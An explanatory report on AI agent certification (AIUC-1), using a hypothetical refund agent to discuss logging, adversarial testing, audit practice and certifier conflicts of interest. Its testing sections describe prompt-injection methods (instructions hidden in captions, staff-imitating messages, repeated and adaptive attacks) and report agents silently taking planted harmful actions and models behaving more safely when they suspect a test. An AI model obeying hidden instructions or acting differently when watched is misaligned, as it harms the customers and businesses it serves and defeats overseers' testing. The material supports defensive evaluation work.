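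ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on logging for AI systems, has been at the final-draft stage since late August 2026. According to StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging (ISO/IEC FDIS 24970)*, it covers common capabilities, requirements and an information model for logging events. A developer that needs a format now can use the individual drafts for ideas, but should expect to adapt its format once the ISO standard is final.

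### Why the model's own reasoning is weak evidence

Many AI models write out reasoning before they act. For the $480 refund, the agent's log might contain, "The lamp and the matching table both arrived broken, a supervisor has approved the total, so I will refund both." This reads like an explanation of the payment, so an investigator might look no further.

AIUC advised the Financial Stability Board against treating a model's displayed reasoning as proof. In its consultation report, the Board noted that this reasoning may not match the steps the model actually took, but also encouraged firms to log it. AIUC argued that a word-for-word record of the reasoning can give false assurance, and that storing it creates risks for privacy, security, legal privilege and trade secrets. It recommended relying on execution records instead and treating a model's summaries of its reasoning as "unverified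 explanations".

The argument is convincing for questions that an outside record can answer. The approval queue can show whether a supervisor approved the refund, so the sentence in the reasoning adds nothing. If the queue has no approval, the sentence is false.

There is still a good case for keeping the text as a supplement, because it can help an investigator decide where to look. If the agent wrote that "a note from staff" had approved the refund, the investigator could search the customer's messages for a planted instruction that might otherwise take hours to find. The evidence would then be the planted instruction itself, not the agent's account of it.

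Reasoning text can also matter as a record of what people were shown. Suppose the agent wrote "this photo may be a copy from another claim" and the approval screen displayed that sentence to the employee who approved the $480. The employee could have read the warning, whatever was happening inside the model. Brömme makes a similar point about discussions among agents, where a record preserves which warnings someone raised before a decision. To show that the employee could have read the warning, the log has to include the text as it stood at the time and evidence that the screen displayed it.

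AIUC-1 is consistent with this. E015's optional ("may") control on full execution chains includes reasoning traces "where available". Emirdag's draft has an optional field for a hash of the reasoning, so that a company can't later substitute a better explanation without detection.

### Privacy and storage

A complete record of a refund contains the customer's name, order history, messages and perhaps a photo of the inside of their home. AIUC-1 has core controls against personal data leaking through logs (A006), and under E015 companies are expected to sanitise stored data. A "may" control under A008 covers removing passwords and other credentials from logs. The developer has to sanitise the logs without removing what an investigator needs. For refunds, the order number, amount, approval and payment reference are usually more important to them than the name and address.

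Removing a record from a hash chain breaks the calculation for the next one. The usual solution is to chain only the hash of each record and store the content separately, as in Emirdag's draft. The retailer can then delete a customer's message on request without breaking the chain, but nobody will be able to check afterwards what the message said.

A hash can reveal the value it replaces. When an operator redacts a value, Emirdag's draft keeps a plain SHA-256 hash of the original. If the value was a phone number, anyone who could see the hash could quickly recover the number by hashing every possible one until they found a match. Mixing a secret random value into each hash prevents this. Emirdag also warns that the times and sequence numbers alone can reveal how busy an agent is, which a retailer may not want competitors to know.

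Storage is cheap for an agent like this one. With 50 refunds a day and 20 kilobytes of text for each, the records would total about 365 megabytes a year. A three-megabyte photo with every claim would add about 55 gigabytes. An agent that reads long documents and makes hundreds of tool calls per task would produce far more data. iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* lists privacy, performance and cost among the factors a company has to balance against the depth of its logging.

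Brömme notes that anchoring each record as soon as it is written fixes its time more precisely but costs more and exposes more information about the agent's activity. Anchoring one code that combines many records' hashes is cheaper but leaves more time to tamper with records before they are anchored. In Emirdag's chain, each record must be final before the next can begin, so an agent that handles many customers at once has to queue its records. At 50 refunds a day the queue would be negligible, and an hourly anchor would leave an engineer at most an hour to rewrite the log unnoticed.

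## Testing the agent's behaviour

The refund agent's execution records cover only the messages that customers sent. A tester can send hundreds of others in minutes, including a request for a refund on a stranger's order. Testing can also expose faults that no control covers, such as an agent inventing a "loyalty refund" and promising it to customers. But the results depend heavily on which situations the tester chose and how hard the tester tried, and certified companies disclose little about either.

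### The six quarterly requirements

AIUC-1 has six requirements for outside testing at least every quarter.

| Requirement | What testers look for | A possible test of the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| B001, adversarial robustness | Weakness to prompt injection, to jailbreaks (attempts by a user to talk a model out of its rules) and to simulated malicious tool calls | A complaint contains a hidden instruction to refund the order twice |
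| C010, harmful outputs | Distressed or angry replies, high-risk advice, offensive content, bias and deception | A customer insults the agent for twenty messages |
| C011, out-of-scope outputs | Replies on subjects outside the agent's job, such as politics or health | A customer asks whether a cut from the broken lamp needs stitches |
| C012, customer-defined risk | Other high-risk outputs on the applicant's own risk list | A customer asks for a refund that consumer law guarantees |
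| D002, hallucinations | Invented answers | A customer asks about a returns rule that doesn't exist |
| D004, tool calls | Unauthorised actions, access to restricted information and decisions beyond the agent's scope | A customer asks for a refund on someone else's order |

Under five of the six requirements, the company must appoint expert third parties and keep records of their qualifications and independence. B001 mentions third parties only in its title, and its text requires a testing programme with tests at least every quarter. The difference has little effect while AIUC runs the tests itself.

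The categories overlap, so a total number of tests can include the same conversation more than once. For example, a complaint that tricks the agent into refunding a stranger's order could count under both B001 and D004. The data and privacy area has no quarterly test of its own, although D004 covers attempts to reach restricted data.

C002 also requires the company to run internal tests, assess the risk of any problems found and get a sign-off before it releases a change that needs formal approval. Outside testers should therefore look for what the developer missed. If they find dozens of obvious faults, the internal testing has probably failed too.

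### From a list of risks to a retest

Testing starts with the risk list that C001 requires, which sorts risks by severity. The retailer might put paying a fraudster and revealing a customer's address at the top, a false promise in the middle and a brusque reply at the bottom. The tester can then spend most of the effort on the top level. Before running any tests, the tester and the company should agree how many failures are acceptable for each risk, because otherwise they may be tempted to choose a limit that the agent has already met.

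Next, the tester writes scenarios. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a structure that would suit most certification tests. Each scenario specified an ordinary task, where the attacker's text would appear, the harmful action the attacker wanted and the criteria for success. For the refund agent, the task could be a complaint about an order that is too old to return, and the attacker's text could be in a photo caption. The agent fails if the payment company's ledger records any refund on that order.

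The tester also needs ordinary cases in which a refund is due. Without them, an agent that refused every customer would get a perfect score.

During the run, the tester should save the full execution record of each conversation as well as the agent's reply. In most of Dziemian and colleagues' scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and gave the user no sign of it. A tester who read only the replies would have recorded that the agent passed those tests.

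The tester or a separate judge then compares each record with the criteria. An agent that correctly refuses a fraudulent refund still fails if it exceeds its authority by opening another customer's order history while deciding. For this reason, *International joint testing exercise*, the UK AI Security Institute's account of tests that eight countries and the European Commission ran together, recommends assessing the steps an agent took as well as the outcome.

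Finally, the company fixes the failures and the tester retests the agent. B001 suggests an owner and a deadline for each fix, based on severity. Suppose six of 400 scenarios failed because the agent believed messages that imitated staff. If the software company added those six messages to a filter, all six scenarios would pass, but a fraudster could get past the filter by rewording the message. A useful retest includes new messages of the same kind, and repeats the ordinary cases to check that the agent still pays genuine customers.

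myctrl.tools lists the typical evidence for D004 as an outside report containing the risks tested, the method, the findings and a record of how long fixes took. That report is more informative than the final score, because a company that went from 60 failures to none in a week may have patched individual messages.

### What certified companies have disclosed

ElevenLabs has published the largest test count. According to AIUC's *ElevenLabs secures first-of-its-kind AI Agent insurance* (2026), its certification involved more than 5,000 adversarial simulations across all six areas of the standard. UiPath reported more than 2,000 risk scenarios across its AI products, and Intercom, which makes customer service software, described quarterly testing across more than a thousand such scenarios.

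None of these announcements includes a failure rate, a pass mark or the tests themselves. AIUC wrote that the testing "proved the robustness" of ElevenLabs' product, but a reader cannot tell how many simulations the product failed before the company fixed it. The counts are also hard to compare, because a "simulation" could be one message and a "scenario" could be a group of fifty related tests.

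The requirements and controls in the July 2026 release of AIUC's standard call for the testing scope, results and follow-up, but set no pass mark or minimum number of tests. A single pass mark for every agent would be a mistake, because a failure rate of one in 200 is tolerable for rude replies but not for misdirected payments. The standard could instead require the company to record a pass mark for each serious risk before testing, as AIUC already recommends to financial institutions when it asks for acceptance criteria.

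Keeping the tests secret makes sense because a developer who had them could train the agent to pass, and a fraudster could use any that still worked. B001 tells companies to restrict access to test documentation. Failure rates are much less sensitive, and a vendor could give them to a buyer in confidence, along with the number of distinct scenarios and the dates. Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* advises buyers to ask for evidence from the latest quarterly retest, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

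### What a clean result shows

Suppose the refund agent goes through 5,000 tests without a failure. Its true failure rate could still be above zero, because a rare failure might not have come up. If the agent fails with probability p on each test and the tests are independent, the chance of no failures in n tests is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

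(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms and using ln(1 − p) ≈ −p for small p gives p ≈ 3/n. For 5,000 tests, the bound is 0.06%. If the true failure rate were higher than that, the chance of seeing no failures in 5,000 tests would be less than one in twenty.

Test results are often not independent, because testers write a limited number of scenarios and then generate many versions of each by changing names, amounts and wording. If 5,000 tests are 50 versions each of 100 scenarios, and the agent handles all versions of a scenario in the same way, the tests provide only 100 independent results. If no test fails, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is then about 3/100, or 3%, rather than 3/5,000, or 0.06%.

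Most real test sets fall between these extremes. The standard adjustment in survey statistics for groups of similar answers divides the number of tests by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of versions per scenario and r measures how alike their results are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). With 50 versions and r = 0.2, the 5,000 tests give about as much information as 460 independent tests.

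| Clean result | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 5,000 unrelated tests | 0.06% |
| 2,000 unrelated tests | 0.15% |
| 5,000 tests from 100 scenarios, r = 0.2 | about 0.65% |
| 5,000 tests from 100 scenarios, r = 1 | 3% |

The bound is also weaker for a buyer who cares about only one kind of failure. If ElevenLabs' 5,000 simulations were spread evenly over the six areas, each area would have had about 830. Finding no failures in one area would give a bound of 0.36% at best.

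If fraudsters sent the refund agent 1,000 hostile messages a year and each success cost the retailer $200, the retailer would expect to lose about $120 a year at a failure rate of 0.06% and $6,000 at 3%. A large shop might accept either loss, but the same uncertainty about the failure rate would matter a great deal for an agent that could move $50,000 at a time.

Even the correct bound applies only to attacks like the ones in the test. If fraudsters write much more convincing messages than the tester did, the true rate could be far above 3%, and more tests with the tester's kind of message would not reveal it.

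A determined attacker can also try more than once. If an attack works 1% of the time, the agent will probably pass a single test and be recorded as safe against it. But someone who sends the attack 100 times has a 63% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63), and after 300 tries the chance is about 95%. *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) treats an attacker as successful if at least one attack works. Limiting how often a customer can try, for example by blocking an account after five suspicious requests, may reduce the danger more than slightly lowering the agent's failure rate.

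### Large studies of attacks on agents

In several recent studies, researchers have tested agents much harder than any certifier has publicly described doing. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), by the security company Gray Swan AI and the UK AI Security Institute, describes a public competition that Gray Swan AI held in March and April 2025. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get agents to break their rules. The agents ran on 22 models in 44 simulated settings, including finance, healthcare and customer support. More than 60,000 attempts succeeded, and every model failed repeatedly.

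Attacks hidden in material the agent read succeeded 27.1% of the time on average, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly into the chat. The refund agent faces both kinds, since a fraudster can write to it or hide text in a photo. The organisers then selected 4,700 successful attacks and ran them against 19 models. The models broke their rules on 20% to 60% of targets after one try, and most came close to 100% after ten. These rates are much higher than an ordinary fraudster would achieve, because the organisers chose attacks that had already worked.

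Gray Swan's later competition, which Dziemian and colleagues described in March 2026, covered only hidden instructions. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attack attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios. The success rate ranged from 0.5% against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both companies have since released stronger models.

That 0.5% is an average across scenarios, and participants succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in only 13 of the 37 that counted. A certification report that gives only an overall rate could hide a similar concentration of failures, which might be in the scenarios that involve payments.

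The competition's rules made attacks easier in some ways than they would be in practice, because participants could see the conversation before writing their text and knew exactly which action to aim for. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe their rates as an upper bound for attacks that get one turn with the agent, and warn against reading them as measures of security in real use.

Public competitions may also be becoming less able to separate good agents from bad ones. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande et al., 2026) reports that attacks from the Gray Swan competition succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. The Google DeepMind team then built a stronger automated attacker, a group of AI agents that work together and adjust to the target's responses. They tested it in 100 simulated scenarios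 against four versions of Gemini and several models that anyone can download. It succeeded reliably even against models that had looked robust, and every model's resistance fell significantly when the attacker became more capable.

Kurakin and colleagues switched off the protections that Google normally runs outside the model, so the study tested the models and not Google's finished products. A certification test on a live product includes such protections. Even so, a vendor's clean result from spring 2026 may be weak evidence of how its product will withstand attackers using models available that autumn.

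The study's attacks aimed to trigger a random, mostly harmless tool call unrelated to the user's request, and certifiers could use the same kind of target. A model may refuse an obviously fraudulent refund because it recognises fraud, yet still obey instructions that strangers have hidden in the material it reads. The refund agent's tester could therefore plant a harmless instruction, such as one to change a customer's newsletter settings, and check whether the agent follows it.

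#### Defences against attackers who adapt

A company that finds a weakness will often add a defence, such as an extra warning in the agent's instructions or a filter for suspicious text. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences. Most had stopped nearly all attacks in their original evaluations, which mostly used fixed lists of known attacks or weak automated ones. When the attacker could adjust to each defence, attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Two defences that relied on careful prompting let through as few as 1% of the fixed attacks but more than 95% of the adaptive ones.

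The team assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power and did not try to measure how much each success cost. That is standard in security research, but a retailer may reasonably care about the cost. An attacker has little reason to spend $5,000 on computing to steal one $200 refund, but the attack becomes worthwhile if it can be reused, and Dziemian and colleagues found that it often can. They reran, on the other models, the 44 selected attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, and between 44% and 81% succeeded, depending on the model.

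*INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark published in October, covers longer tasks. It combines 40 tasks with 56 attack scenarios and reports results from 41,824 runs on 19 models. A substantial fraction of the attacks changed what the agent did, the agents rarely refused outright, and more capable models were not necessarily more robust. Filters built for chat worked poorly on text hidden in an agent's surroundings. Giving the agent stronger instructions was the most effective single defence, but its effect on ordinary work varied by model, which is another reason to include ordinary cases in a retest.

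These results mean that a score against a fixed list of attacks is weak evidence, though some certified agents may still be hard to trick because they combine several defences and have few tools. A test report should state whether the attacker could adapt, how many tries it had for each target and which model or people wrote the attacks.

### Production system or replica

A test on the live system avoids any differences between the real agent and a replica, but it moves real money. The tester can limit the damage by placing genuine orders with their own cards, so that any wrongful refund goes to an account they control. Attempts to reach a stranger's order should target a second account the tester owns, so that no customer's address leaks.

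A replica lets the tester run riskier tests, such as removing the refund cap to see what the agent would do without it. The main danger is a fault in the replica that looks like good behaviour. If the dummy payment tool times out, for example, the agent pays nobody and passes. In the exercise that UK AISI describes, two models ran into software bugs in the test environment on 13% to 40% of the cybersecurity tasks they failed. The tester should therefore check that the agent can complete an ordinary refund in the replica before counting any refusals.

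A cheaper option is to replay part of a recorded conversation. For the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan took 85 real agent sessions, inserted an automated attacker's text at a chosen point and let the model under test continue from there. The report warns that comparisons between models need caution, because a model may behave unexpectedly when continuing a session that another model began, and because Gray Swan had trained the attacker against Claude models. Replay would suit a quick check of a new model for the refund agent, but the quarterly tests should run whole conversations.

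### Fixed or fresh scenarios

Using the same scenarios every quarter makes it possible to see whether the agent has improved, for example from 12 failures in 400 scenarios in March to 3 in June. But the developer has had three months to fix the cases that failed, so the June figure will probably make the agent look more reliable than it is.

Fresh scenarios avoid this problem but make comparisons harder, because June's may be easier than March's. The practical solution is to use both repeated and fresh scenarios and report the results separately. Suppose the refund agent passes 99% of the repeated scenarios and 91% of the fresh ones. The gap suggests that the developer has been fixing individual cases, and the 91% is the better estimate of how the agent would handle a new fraudster. AIUC-1's controls don't require either kind of scenario.

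### Human or AI judges

The tester has to decide whether each of the 5,000 conversations contains a failure. For payments, a short program can do this by comparing the ledger with the rule. Dziemian and colleagues used a program like this to check whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and an AI model to score the agent's visible reply from 0 to 10. A reply had to score above 7 on each criterion. They chose this threshold from experience in earlier competitions and did not tune it on the new data. A different threshold would have produced different success rates.

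AI judges are cheap, but they make mistakes. In the joint exercise, which covered about 1,500 tasks in nine languages, one AI judge disagreed with human reviewers on whether an agent had behaved safely about 23% of the time, and another about 28%. For most languages the AI judges were more lenient than the human reviewers, because they missed nuances and inconsistencies. The exercise used older models, and newer judges may do better.

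Disagreement doesn't always mean the judge missed a failure, since the judge was sometimes stricter and people make mistakes too. If a judge misses a quarter of failures at random, the bound on the failure rate after 5,000 unrelated tests with no detected failures rises only slightly, from 0.06% to 3/(5,000 × 0.75), or 0.08%. A judge that always misses the same kind of failure, such as the agent reading a stranger's order history before refusing a refund, is a more serious problem because running more tests would not reveal it.

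A sensible arrangement is to have programs check tool calls, AI judges grade written replies, and people review every suspected serious failure plus a random sample of the passes. If people review 200 passes and find 6 missed failures, about 3% of passes are missed failures. In 5,000 tests with almost no reported failures, that would mean about 150 uncounted failures.

### Agents that recognise a test

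A model may behave better if it works out that it is being tested. *SayDo (2026)*, a benchmark of how safely AI models control robots, checked the models' written reasoning for signs that they suspected a test. In hazardous tasks, it found such signs in 19% of single-turn episodes and 6% of longer ones, mostly from one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. That model acted unsafely in 24% of its episodes with such signs and 39% of those without.

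If the refund agent's model behaved that way, and suspected a test in a third of test conversations but never in real ones, the tester would measure a failure rate of 34% when the real rate was 39%. But the gap in the robot study may have another cause. The episodes that looked most like tests may also have been the most obviously dangerous, and a model might refuse those anyway. In one episode, the model reasoned that the task was a simulated evaluation in which refusing might be correct, but still carried out the instruction.

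Other research is mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises earlier work in which models could tell tests from real use well above chance, and in which this awareness often accompanied safer behaviour. It also cites a 2026 experiment by Knecht and colleagues, in which adding or removing remarks about being tested from a model's reasoning had at most small effects on its answers. The paper raises the possibility that a model behaves more safely in tests without writing anything about them, so a log without such remarks doesn't rule out that awareness of the test affected the model's behaviour.

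An agent can probably recognise a certification test easily unless the tester takes care. Fifty complaints in ten minutes from accounts named "Test Customer" don't resemble a shop's normal traffic, so a tester can use realistic names and orders and spread the messages over several weeks. The retailer can then compare the agent's behaviour in the test with the execution records. If the agent asks a person for approval in 30% of test conversations but only 5% of similar real ones, the test conditions are affecting its behaviour.

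### Results that vary between runs

An agent can grant a refund one day and refuse it the next in response to the same message, because most models generate text partly at random. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same models, many failed. Even among the most robust model families, the repeat success rate was only somewhere above 50%.

If an attack works half the time and the developer's fix does nothing, a single retest still has a 50% chance of passing. The chance of ten passes in a row is only about one in a thousand, so after a fix the tester should run each previously failed scenario at least ten times. To find new weaknesses, it is usually better to spend the same effort on more scenarios, running each two or three times.

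In the joint exercise, one model became less accurate as the testers raised its temperature, the setting that controls randomness, while another's accuracy barely changed. Tests should therefore use the settings that customers get, and the report should state those settings.

### Testing the agent and its limits separately

A skilled attacker can probably trick the agent eventually, so the tester should also find out what happens when an attack succeeds. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes more than 20,000 attacks by an adaptive attacker on nine ways of protecting secrets held by a model. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only one that did not fail was an ordinary software filter that checked each reply before the user received it, and it leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks.

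The refund cap in the payment software is a similar defence, though ordinary software can enforce only rules that someone can state exactly. It can refuse a $250 refund, but it can't reliably recognise a false promise or bad medical advice. For those failures, the retailer depends on the model and on judges who may miss them.

For payments, a good report gives separate results for the agent and the software. Suppose the tester makes 1,000 attempts, the agent requests an unauthorised refund in 12 of them, and the payment software refuses all 12. A report with only the final outcome would show no failures in 1,000 attempts, which seems to limit the failure rate to 0.3%. But the software faced only 12 bad requests, so its failure rate could still be as high as 22%. If a new attack doubled the number of bad requests, the retailer would be relying on a safeguard that had received little testing.

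The tester can send bad requests to the payment software without going through the agent. If the software rejected all of about 3,000 such requests, the upper bound on its failure rate would fall to 0.1%, and a program could send that many in a few minutes. The requests would have to differ in amount, timing and order history, since ordinary software gives the same answer to the same request every time.

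## Auditing the evidence, issuing the certificate and renewing it

When the testing ends, AIUC reviews its own results and an audit firm's report on the refund agent's controls, then decides whether to issue the certificate. Schellman was the only audit firm for AIUC-1 at first, but when Sensiba joined in the summer of 2026, AIUC also listed Coalfire, BDO, Grant Thornton and Mastermind as auditors. BSI, Britain's national standards body, also sells the audit. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* describes the audit firm's part as an "Operational Controls Audit" of governance, policies, processes and controls. Mindgard says the auditor is responsible for the adversarial tests, but AIUC and Schellman both assign them to AIUC.

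The split suits each side's skills, since audit firms have long experience of checking approvals and access lists, and AIUC has a library of attacks. But it also allows the two to examine different versions of the agent without noticing. If AIUC attacked version 2.3 in the fourth week, and the software company released version 2.4 before the auditor read the configuration in the sixth, the certificate would rest on tests of one version and an audit of another. The auditor can prevent this by comparing the version number and the hash of the instructions in the test report with those in the live system.

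### Who checks the auditor

| | AIUC-1 | SOC 2 | ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who examines the evidence | An audit firm, with AIUC running the tests | A licensed accounting firm | A certification body |
| Who decides the result | AIUC | The same accounting firm, in its opinion | Someone at the certification body who was not on the audit team |
| Who checks the examiner | AIUC | Licensing boards and reviewers from other accounting firms | A national accreditation body |
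| How long the result lasts | 12 months, with quarterly tests | No fixed term; the report covers a past date or period | Three years, with yearly surveillance audits |

An accounting firm that signs a careless SOC 2 opinion risks its licence. Another accounting firm reviews a sample of its work every few years, and the AICPA's Peer Review Board has given those reviewers guidance on SOC 2 risks, according to the Journal of Accountancy, the AICPA's magazine. The magazine has also published advice on the ethics risks involving tool providers, which were at the centre of the Delve allegations. But reviewers see only some of a firm's past reports, so careless work could go undetected for some time.

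ISO/IEC 42001 has more outside checks. Since 2025, the national bodies that accredit its certifiers have had a dedicated standard, ISO/IEC 42006, which BSI called the first international standard for bodies that audit AI management systems. India's accreditation body, NABCB, begins with a document review. Its *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026) is a checklist that includes the ISO/IEC 42006 requirements. The certifier completes one column and the assessors fill in the rest, with space for two rounds of responses. ANAB, the American body, publishes the names of certifiers that have applied and answers every comment it receives within 30 days of the application.

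BSI works under both arrangements. National bodies in the United States, the Netherlands and Britain have accredited it for ISO/IEC 42001, and it was the first certifier that UKAS, the British body, accredited for that standard (BSI, 2025). AIUC is the only accreditor for AIUC-1. It observed Sensiba's audit of Cresta, which is normal practice, since national bodies also watch certifiers at work. However, international rules bar a national accreditation body from offering the certification services it accredits, and AIUC both accredits the auditors and issues the certificates.

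### How an auditor samples and reaches a conclusion

Suppose the retailer's staff approved 2,000 refunds above the $200 limit last year. Once the auditor has matched the list of approvals with the payment company's ledger, a program can check that every such refund was approved beforehand. A person has to judge whether the employee had good grounds to approve it, so the auditor reads perhaps 25 cases picked at random.

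Even if all 25 are sound, some of the other 1,975 may not be. The calculation is the same as for a clean test result. With 90% confidence, a level auditors often use, fewer than about 9% of approvals are unsound, since 0.912^25 ≈ 0.1. That could still mean up to about 175 unsound approvals in the year. If one of the 25 is unsound, the limit rises to about 15%, or nearly 300 approvals.

When a control does not work in a particular case, auditors call it an exception. Suppose the payment company sent a $310 refund at 14:05 and the approval came at 14:20. The auditor records what the control required, what happened, and the company's explanation that the approval queue was down that afternoon and a supervisor paid by hand. The explanation needs evidence too, so the auditor can look for the outage in the system's records and then read every refund from that afternoon instead of drawing another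 random sample. If eleven more went out unapproved, the approval control does not work when the queue is down.

The standards treat such an exception differently. In a SOC 2 Type 2 report, the accountant lists it beside the test that found it, often with the company's response. The opinion may still be clean if the controls as a whole met the criteria, and otherwise the accountant qualifies it. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor classes the problem as a major or minor nonconformity, and the company must correct a major one before it gets the certificate. The Cloud Security Alliance describes the last step of AIUC-1 certification as an evaluation that ends in "a determination of conformance", so the outcome has to be yes or no. AIUC is separate from the firm whose audit it reviews, but it judges its own work on the adversarial tests.

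### What the report contains and the badge does not

A report can show that the agent failed 60 tests in the first round, that the approval queue let twelve refunds through, and that the software company has until June to fix it, but the badge on the company's website shows none of this. AIUC suggested in its advice to the Financial Stability Board that an assurance record could include the date and scope of testing, open findings and conditions, the accountable owner, and a status such as "conditionally approved", "restricted" or "suspended".

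Public registries give a little more information than a badge. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026) added AIUC-1 certificates to its STAR registry in June. Its *STAR Registry Listing for Alpharun* has a general explanation of AIUC-1 and a one-line description of the company's product, an AI platform for coaching salespeople. A listing like this helps a buyer spot a false claim of certification, but the buyer needs the audit report to learn about exceptions. A status field of the kind AIUC proposed would be an easy way to alert buyers to a problem without revealing the weakness itself.

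### The conflict of interest

Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1* calls AIUC's roles an "incentive chain". AIUC writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificate and sells insurance that the certificate makes possible. It also accredits the auditors. According to Zeltser, the security researcher Zack Korman argues that conflicts of interest arise at every step.

AIUC might leave a demanding control on the "may" list because making it a core control would put off applicants. It also decides how hard to attack each agent, and the requirements and controls set no pass mark. Each time it refuses an applicant, it loses a certificate and perhaps an insurance sale. An audit firm that thought AIUC's tests were too gentle would have to criticise the company that accredits it. Nobody in this debate has produced an example of AIUC giving in to these incentives.

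The vendor also chooses and pays the auditor. Audit firms compete for repeat business, and Zeltser writes that promises of "fast and easy" audits have already threatened the credibility of SOC reports. Firms can also have other ties to the vendors they audit. Schellman (2026) listed "certification guidance" among its services under the partnership with AIUC, alongside collecting evidence and reporting. If guidance means explaining the requirements, it does no harm, but an auditor who helped design a control would find it hard to report that the control failed. KPMG has an AI product with an AIUC-1 certificate. If KPMG later became an AIUC-1 auditor, AIUC would be supervising a firm that is also its customer.

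#### The comparison with credit rating agencies

Zeltser considers credit ratings the closest precedent. Bond issuers pay an agency to rate their bonds, and an issuer that expects a poor rating can try another agency. This arrangement contributed to inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis.

The comparison fits the auditors better than it fits AIUC. A vendor can choose among several audit firms, but only AIUC issues AIUC-1 certificates, so a vendor that fails can't get a more lenient decision on the same standard from another certifier. It can still drop AIUC-1 and show customers a SOC 2 report instead, which puts some commercial pressure on AIUC. Before 2008, regulations also required many investors to use ratings, whereas AIUC-1 is voluntary, so buyers are freer to ignore it.

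Agent certificates, however, are harder to check than credit ratings. Rating agencies had decades of data on defaults, which anyone could compare with the ratings. Certified agents have no such history, so a lenient certifier could go unnoticed for years.

AIUC acknowledged part of the problem in the same filing, where it disclosed its commercial interest in outside assurance and warned that relying on a few assurance providers or testing methods can become "a source of correlated false confidence". The warning applies to AIUC-1, since one company tests every certified agent. If AIUC's tests missed a type of attack, many certified agents could be open to it at once.

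### Who loses money when a certified agent fails

AIUC's founders reply that their insurance business gives them a reason to certify strictly, because AIUC would directly bear losses caused by any weak agents it certified. Rating agencies had no such stake in the bonds they rated.

The strength of this reply depends on who pays the claims. According to Mindgard, which cites unnamed media reports, AIUC is not a licensed insurer. It works as an underwriting agent, which designs the cover, sets the price and signs up customers, while a licensed insurer issues the policy and pays the claims. Mindgard names Beazley as one such insurer. AIUC earns a commission on the premiums, and may earn more if claims are low.

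As a hypothetical example, suppose customers pay $10 million in premiums, and AIUC receives 15% of that plus 10% of what remains after commission and claims.

| | Claims of $4 million | Claims of $20 million |
|---|---|---|
| AIUC's commission | $1.5 million | $1.5 million |
| AIUC's share of the remainder | $0.45 million | nothing |
| Insurer's result, before other costs | $4.05 million profit | $11.5 million loss |

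In the bad year AIUC's income falls by 23%, and the insurer loses more than the year's premiums. The insurer might then end the partnership, which is a serious threat to a young company, but AIUC would already have collected its certification income. Certified agents whose makers buy no insurance would not affect the commission, however much harm they did.

The reply is therefore partly right. AIUC has a reason to avoid certifying bad agents, and it is stronger than a rating agency's was. But if Mindgard's account is accurate, that reason is much weaker than the phrase "hit AIUC directly" suggests. The insurer has the most to lose. Evidence that the insurer reads the full test results and sometimes refuses to cover an agent AIUC has passed would be a better argument for the certificate. AIUC could also bear a fixed share of every claim and publish the figure.

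### The joint offering with the AICPA

The joint certification from the AICPA and AIUC consists of a SOC 2 report and an AIUC-1 assessment. It is still in a pilot, and the partners expect to launch it fully in early 2027, according to the Journal of Accountancy.

A firm presumably needs both an accounting licence and accreditation from AIUC to perform the whole engagement, unless the partners change the rules before the launch. Schellman and Sensiba already have both. BSI is not an accounting firm, so it could not sign the SOC 2 report.

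The partnership should help keep auditors independent. Accountants are not allowed to own shares in a client whose controls they attest to, or to accept a fee that depends on the result. If the AICPA extended peer review to AIUC-1 audits, someone other than AIUC would check the auditors' work.

It does much less about AIUC's conflicts of interest. The accountants' rules cover the relationship between an accountant and a client, and AIUC would still write the standard, test the agent by attacking it, issue the AIUC-1 certificate and sell the insurance. The AICPA also now has a product to promote, so it is a less detached judge of AIUC-1 than it was a year ago. Handing accreditation to the AICPA, or to a national body such as ANAB, would be a bigger reform than putting the two names on one certificate.

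### Renewal

An AIUC-1 certificate lasts 12 months, as long as the quarterly tests continue, according to Fin. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate lasts three years. startiso's training course *Certification Journey* puts the surveillance audits at roughly 9 to 12 and 21 to 24 months after certification. A SOC 2 Type 2 report usually covers six to twelve months, according to Fini's *What is the AIUC-1 standard*, and companies commission a new one when customers begin to consider the old one out of date.

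The quarterly tests cover only the agent's behaviour. The auditor checks other controls, such as who can raise the refund limit, only once a year. Between audits, the company is supposed to check them itself. B007 requires a review of access rights at least every quarter, and E008 requires a quarterly review of decisions on system changes and model selection. At renewal, the auditor should find records of four reviews of each kind. If the January review found that two former engineers could still change the limit and the April review found the same two, the company was holding the reviews but not acting on them.

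Mindgard reports that AIUC has published no procedure or grace period for an agent that fails a quarterly test. The company might lose its certificate, or might have time to fix the fault while still displaying the badge on its website. Older certifiers are more open about this. The grounds in TUV USA's *Suspension, Withdrawal and Changes on Certification* (2022) include failure to make required corrections, improper use of the certificate or logo, unacceptable changes to the quality system, and failure to adopt changes in the scheme's rules. AIUC should publish a similar list, with deadlines.

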